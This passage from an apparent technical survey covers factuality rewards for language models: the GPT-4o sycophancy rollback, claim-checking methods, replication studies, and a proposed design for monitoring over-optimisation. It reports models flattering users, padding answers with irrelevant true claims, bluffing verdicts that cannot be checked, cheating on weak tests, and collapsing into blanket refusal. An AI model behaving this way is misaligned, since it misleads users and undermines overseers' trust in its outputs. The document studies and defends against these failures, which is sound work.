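### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Few developers have publicly described how a fault got past their checks. OpenAI did so in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which concerns an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions.

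OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which tested it on fixed sets of problems, were generally positive. So were its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no evaluation for sycophancy, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. Its A/B tests also included these ratings, alongside users' preferences and patterns of use. If users reward agreement, a model trained partly on their ratings should do well in a test that counts those ratings. This is close to what the premise about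 shared features predicts.

The case is less informative about unsupported claims. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not isolate the effect of the new reward or report whether the update led to more false or invented statements. Agreeing with a user's mistaken belief can involve an unsupported claim, but a model can flatter or encourage a user without making one.

The fault was also visible in the model's responses. OpenAI's other checks missed it because none measured it, but testers sensed it by talking to the model, and OpenAI concluded within days of the release that something was wrong. A rise in invented references could have taken longer to notice, since users would have had to look the references up. At the time, OpenAI used its hallucination evaluations mostly to track progress, not to block launches. It has since committed to treating hallucination as a possible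 reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good.

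## Checks that can reveal the gap, and how they fail

Looking a reference up works because it brings in information that the answer does not contain. In the earlier notation, a check that reads only the answer has the form h(z). A check that can reveal the gap has the form

$$h(z, e)$$

where e comes from outside the answer. It could be a set of search results, the output of a program or the notes of someone who went to a library. It must also tend to differ between claims that have evidence and claims that do not. A failed search for the Harwick Readers' Survey is informative if the same search would have found a real survey of that kind, but not if most such surveys were never put online.

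Rubric dropout and the diagnostic from the policy's own probabilities do not meet this requirement, because neither brings in new evidence.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

FActScore, a 2023 method for checking biographies, introduced the usual way of bringing in evidence. VeriScore, from 2024, extends it to other subjects. These methods work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that each state one thing. VeriScore keeps only claims that evidence could settle.
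2. A search looks for evidence on each claim.
3. A language model compares the claim with the results and labels it supported or unsupported.
4. A formula turns the labels into a score.

If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, the common formulas are

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\!\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}$$

P is precision, and R_K measures coverage, where K is the number of supported claims expected from a full answer. F₁@K combines the two and is high only when both are high.

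Suppose that K is 20 and four policies answer the same question about a lawyer. In the last column, irrelevant claims count as unsupported.

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | F₁@20 | F₁@20, relevant claims only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One safe sentence | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full and mostly sound | 20 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Padded with guesses | 60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
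| Mostly about the law in general | 25 | 24 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Precision alone favours the single sentence. Counting supported claims favours the padded answer, although half of its claims are unsupported. F₁ avoids both problems but ranks the off-topic answer first. Only the measure in the last column ranks the full answer first.

The off-topic answer resembles a real one. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy's answer to the question "Who is Leon Wildes?" The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, stated that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

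### Training on claim-level scores

To prevent such answers, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined three terms in one reward:

$$R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{a judge prefers the answer to the original model's}]$$

The terms represent precision, detail and relevance. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with different combinations of them and averaged the results over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

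| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The third row looks like over-optimisation against a proxy that uses outside evidence. It has the highest precision and the most supported claims but the lowest win rate, because the policy added general statements that were true but irrelevant. GPT-4o is a poor judge of whether evidence exists, but it can assess relevance from the text, so its verdict is more credible here.

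With training on precision alone, the number of supported claims per answer rose while unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.1. The total fell only from about 46 to 40, so answers did not shrink to the safe sentence or two that the example above might suggest. The extra 1 in the denominator probably helped, since one correct claim out of one earns only 0.5, while 20 out of 20 earn 0.95.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different language models to check claims in training and in the final evaluation. But both checks followed VeriScore's procedure, so a weakness in that procedure could let the same claim pass both. The researchers acknowledge this risk and had no human fact-checks.

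### Five methods on a common benchmark

Independent replication has been less encouraging. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five methods that earlier papers had reported as successful:

- FLAME trains on pairs of answers, ranked in advance by precision when the question asks for facts.
- FactAlign labels answers as good or bad by their F₁, and also labels individual sentences.
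- FactGRPO is their name for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues.
- KnowRL and FAITH train on short questions with known answers and give some credit for admitting ignorance.

None of the published results reproduced in full. The original papers used different models, data and measures, so Amatya and colleagues then trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model with each of the five methods. They tested the resulting models on about 490 biographies, 250 other requests for facts and two sets of short questions, including TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions.

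| Method | Claims per biography | Precision | F₁@20, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 0.291 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 0.342 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 0.036 | 17.0% |

FAITH has the highest precision because it generates almost no text. The only other statistically significant improvement in long answers is FactGRPO's small gain of 0.017 in the fourth column.

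These results do not refute the original papers, because Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and gave FactGRPO about a tenth of its published number of steps. The two large losses on TruthfulQA came from supervised fine-tuning, which lowered accuracy to 23.6% for FactGRPO and 16.5% for FAITH before training with rewards began.

In the study's analysis of the rewards, about two-fifths of the long answers contained filler, meaning claims that are true but do not address the question, and FactGRPO's reward rose with the amount of filler. The reward's relevance term was too weak to prevent this, contributing about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. But filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for methods that wrote long answers, so there is no sign that this short run taught the policy to write more of it.

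FAITH's reward can give credit for brevity because its reward model learned from labels that count a prediction as correct if the reference answer contains it. A fragment of the right answer can therefore pass. Amatya and colleagues point out that this does not prove a preference for short answers. The average biography had already shrunk from 274 words to three during supervised fine-tuning on short answers.

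They also scored every method's answers with every method's reward. Only two rewards gave their own method's answers the highest scores, and FactGRPO's did so only because the other answers failed its formatting test. FLAME's reward gave the untrained model's answers higher scores than FLAME's. The rewards for KnowRL and FAITH gave FLAME's answers higher scores than the untrained model's, although FLAME did not beat the untrained model on any of the benchmarks. A rise in any of these rewards is therefore poor evidence of progress on the benchmarks.

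The benchmarks also have faults. K is the median number of claims across a group of models, and using a different group changed F₁ by more than 0.1 for identical answers.

### When the search finds nothing

If its search finds no support for a true claim, VeriScore gives that claim the same label as a false one. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims by hand without seeing the automatic labels. Where they agreed with each other, VeriScore's label was correct for 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected.

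If these rates held in general and VeriScore accepted 40 of 100 claims, about 60 would actually be supported, 39 of those it accepted and 21 of those it rejected. Most of its errors would therefore be rejections of supported claims. A policy trained against it could learn to leave out true claims about poorly documented subjects.

The choice of evidence affects the results more than the choice of training method does. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the methods changed.

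A different rule is to penalise only claims that the evidence contradicts. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) give an answer a reward of 1 if a language model finds no contradiction between it and the retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. Before training, 61.9% of the claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers were not supported by evidence. Training with this binary reward lowered the figure to 37.5%, and training with VeriScore as the reward lowered it to 40.6%. Training with a language-model judge that rated overall quality raised it to 65.4%.

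This comparison supports the requirement for outside information, since the two rewards that used retrieved documents reduced unsupported claims and the general judge did not. In biographies, the binary reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Ratings of the model's general chat answers also held up, whereas they fell sharply with VeriScore. (The researchers stopped training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, which limited the damage that could appear.)

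The all-or-nothing reward encourages the policy to drop doubtful claims. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of avoiding contradiction, an answer with 10 claims earns the reward 60% of the time and one with 30 claims only 21% of the time. The reward therefore also favours saying very little, and when Chen, Asai and colleagues weakened the KL penalty, the policy began to write short, uninformative answers.

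The rule can also miss citations of sources that do not exist. No document contradicts the Harwick Readers' Survey, so an answer that cites it could get full marks. The experiment provides little evidence about this case, because the researchers discarded training prompts with fewer than three retrieved documents. Unsupported claims still fell in the final test, perhaps because a policy that learns to avoid contradictions becomes more cautious in general.

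A checker could avoid this choice by using three labels: supported, contradicted and not found. Developers would still have to decide how much reward to give a claim labelled "not found".

### Reward models that use search tools

A reward model can choose what to look up instead of following a fixed procedure. In *OpenReward*, Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained one to compare two long answers after calling search tools. They made 27,000 training pairs by having a language model answer each question twice, with and without a source document, and treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

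The table gives accuracy on test pairs about general knowledge, science and medicine, made in the same way.

| Scorer | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.6% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 54.1% | 62.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 58.3% | 63.2% |
| 7-billion-parameter models trained on the pairs | 68.0% | 91.3% |

Without tools, the general models did little better than guessing. Access to tools added only 2 to 9 points, so a scorer also needs to learn how to use what it finds. The last row is the most useful comparison because both models trained on the same pairs, although their earlier training differed as well as their tools.

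The labels record which answer had a source document, not which claims are true. An answer written from memory may be entirely correct, and a scorer could learn to favour whichever answer looks more like the documents it retrieves. The test shows that search helps a scorer recognise answers based on sources, which is similar to detecting unsupported claims but not the same. On two general benchmarks, the model averaged 78.5%, against 78.1% for a rival without tools.

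Searching also takes a lot of time and computing power. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut this to less than five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but the checking needed 32 high-end graphics processors, in addition to the 40 used for training. Chen, Asai and colleagues process two to four times as many answers as a VeriScore reward would in the same time, because their verifier reads the whole answer at once and the documents are already stored.

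*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a system that saves effort by checking facts only when a language model judges, from the request, that the answer is likely to contain factual claims. In best-of-n, the system chose better answers than ArmoRM, the reward model it builds on. ArmoRM is one of the reward models that Leng and colleagues found to favour stated confidence. But because the decision to check facts depends only on the request, an invented statistic in a poem or pep talk might go unchecked.

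### Credit for saying "I don't know"

A policy without evidence can admit that it does not know. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1, an admission earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. Answering is worthwhile on average if the probability of being right, p, satisfies

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1, the policy should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with λ = 3, when it is more than 75% likely. If its chance of being right is below the threshold for nearly every training question, the best response is nearly always to refuse.

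KnowRL gives 2 for a correct answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, so refusing is better whenever the chance of answering correctly is below two-thirds. In four of the runs by Amatya and colleagues, the policy refused 97% to 100% of the time by the last fifth of training. These runs either used the higher learning rate in the published code or skipped a preliminary stage of supervised training. With the same rewards, but with that stage and the lower learning rate given in the paper, the policy refused 0.2% of the time.

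A common way of reporting accuracy, which leaves out refused questions, can hide the collapse. KnowRL's published model scored 5.7% on 500 difficult questions, up from 2.0% before training, but its refusal rate had risen from 10.2% to 93.0% and its number of correct answers had fallen from nine to two.

The binary reward of Chen, Asai and colleagues gives admitting ignorance the same credit as a correct answer, so a policy that always abstained would receive the full reward. The KL penalty kept their policy from doing this. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, it abstained 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When it had to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, about the same as the 20.2% before training. Testing a policy both with and without the option to abstain distinguishes greater caution from lost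 knowledge.

### When checked rewards teach a policy to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied rewards that cover both claims a program can confirm and claims it cannot. In one task, the policy must decide whether a Python function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Tests cannot prove that a function is correct, so the policy is rewarded for answering "correct" even though nothing checks that answer. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a bluff when the function is buggy.

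Suppose that "correct" earns b, a confirmed bug earns r, and a fraction p of the policy's attempts to demonstrate a bug succeed. An attempt earns pr on average, so the simplest prediction is that the policy will keep reporting bugs if

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

If p is 0.7 and b is 1, a reward of r = 1.2 gives p × r = 0.84, which is below b, so training should teach bluffing. Raising r to 1.6 gives 1.12, which is above b, so training should not teach it.

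The researchers tested this with small models on logic problems, code and school mathematics. They call a run collapsed if the policy ends up giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, but most runs with a ratio well below 1 did.

Some runs with pr/b slightly below 1 recovered. To find out why, Bottman and Oblomkov replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, all nine lottery runs collapsed, while five of the nine checker runs ended at least 60% honest. Rewards from the real checker had trained the policy to make better attempts, which raised p until pr/b exceeded 1. Runs recovered only if p rose before bluffs had replaced the attempts.

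Training on functions that really are correct complicates the picture, because it teaches the policy to say "correct" more often in general. The full condition for a training step to increase honesty is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where p̃ is the success rate weighted towards problems on which the policy still gives both verdicts, and κ measures the pull from the correct functions. On code, 1 + κ was about 2.1 at the start and fell as the policy settled on the right verdict for those functions. Runs at a ratio of 1.25 first dropped almost to zero honesty and were still recovering when training ended.

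Rewarding confirmed bugs much more heavily also did harm. At a ratio of 3, the two code models classified only 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. The researchers recommend measuring p on the model itself and keeping the ratio above 1 but below the level that causes these false alarms. They also suggest starting with a high reward for attempts and reducing it once p has risen.

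The same condition covers abstention, since "I don't know" earns a guaranteed reward that no checker can overturn. For the mathematics problems, where p = 0.70, the condition predicts that the policy will stop answering altogether once λ exceeds 2.3. In the experiments, the policy still answered when λ was about 3 and had stopped when it was about 9.

These are small models, with at most 3.8 billion parameters and 200 training steps, and many of the results come from single runs. Bottman and Oblomkov did not test open-ended writing. Suppose their condition carried over to citations, with reward r for a source the checker can find and b for one it cannot. Inventing a source would then earn more reward on average whenever the policy could produce a confirmed source less than b/r of the time.

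### Where to spend a limited checking budget

Developers can rarely run their best checker on every training answer. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which answers to check, using code and arithmetic tasks in which a policy could pass weak tests by cheating. Their training algorithm compares each answer with others to the same problem, so a cheating answer that passes gets the largest boost when few others pass. In a group of 16, a passing answer gets a boost of 3.75 if it is the only one to pass and 0.56 if 12 pass.

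They therefore checked the groups with the fewest passes first. They scored a caught cheat as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it. On coding problems, when they could check up to a third of the passing answers, cheating fell almost to zero within about ten steps in all three runs. When they checked groups in random order, with the same penalty and one-third limit, cheating was still between 36% and 52% late in training.

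The method depends on the stronger checker being reliable, which is easier to ensure for code than for citations. The checker also becomes part of the proxy, because its verdicts now change the reward, so a developer who uses this method still needs a separate check for monitoring.

### A monitoring design for one training run

The design below follows from the evidence in this and earlier sections. It is not an established standard, and its numbers are starting points.

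Before training, the developer tests the checker on pairs of answers that differ only in their evidence, and sets three things aside:

- Two sets of 400 prompts. In each set, 200 concern well-documented subjects, 100 concern obscure but real ones and 100 concern things that do not exist.
- A claim-level checker from a different model family than the reward's, with a different source of evidence. Its verdicts never influence the reward or the choice of training data.
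- A few people who can check claims with full access to sources and no strict time limit.

The developer runs the checker on the first set of prompts before training and then every 25 steps, about as often as Mahmoud et al. and Yang et al. ran their stronger judges. The policy generates one randomly sampled answer per prompt, because taking the best of several would measure best-of-n instead. The developer also checks the 50 highest-scoring answers from recent training, because fabricated answers can be common among the highest scores while they are still rare overall.

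Each claim is labelled supported, contradicted or not found, and relevant or irrelevant. For an answer that makes claims, the gold score is

$$g = F_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - P)$$

where both terms count only relevant claims as supported. An entirely invented answer scores −0.5. An admission of ignorance scores 0 if the subject is real and 1 if it does not exist, so a policy that always abstained would average 0.25. The weight of one half expresses how much worse invention is than silence. This is a judgement about values, and the developer should fix it before seeing any results.

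A result counts as over-optimisation if, at two checks in a row, the proxy score on these prompts is higher than at an earlier checkpoint and the gold score is lower by more than two standard errors. If the change in gold score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across prompts, the standard error for 400 prompts is 0.015, so the gold score would have to fall by more than 0.03. The earlier checkpoint may have looked best partly by luck, so the developer then repeats the comparison on the second set of prompts, which must stay unused until then.

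| Result while the proxy score rises | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score falls on both sets | Over-optimisation | Return to the earlier checkpoint and repair the reward |
| Gold score stays level | Further training brings no measured benefit | Stop |
| Precision rises but correct answers become fewer | Growing abstention or very short answers | Reduce the credit for abstaining |
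| Unsupported claims increase only among the top-scoring answers | Early sign of a blind spot | Check more answers and inspect the reward |
| The checker's score rises but people's ratings do not | The checker shares a fault with the reward | Replace the checker |

For the last row, people check 50 of the answers at every fourth round, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them or how the checker labelled them. They should examine claims that the checker accepted as well as those it rejected. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 for a human check of one long answer. A 500-step run would need six of these human-checked rounds, or 300 answers, costing about $1,200. Claims that people cannot settle either should be counted separately, as neither supported nor invented.
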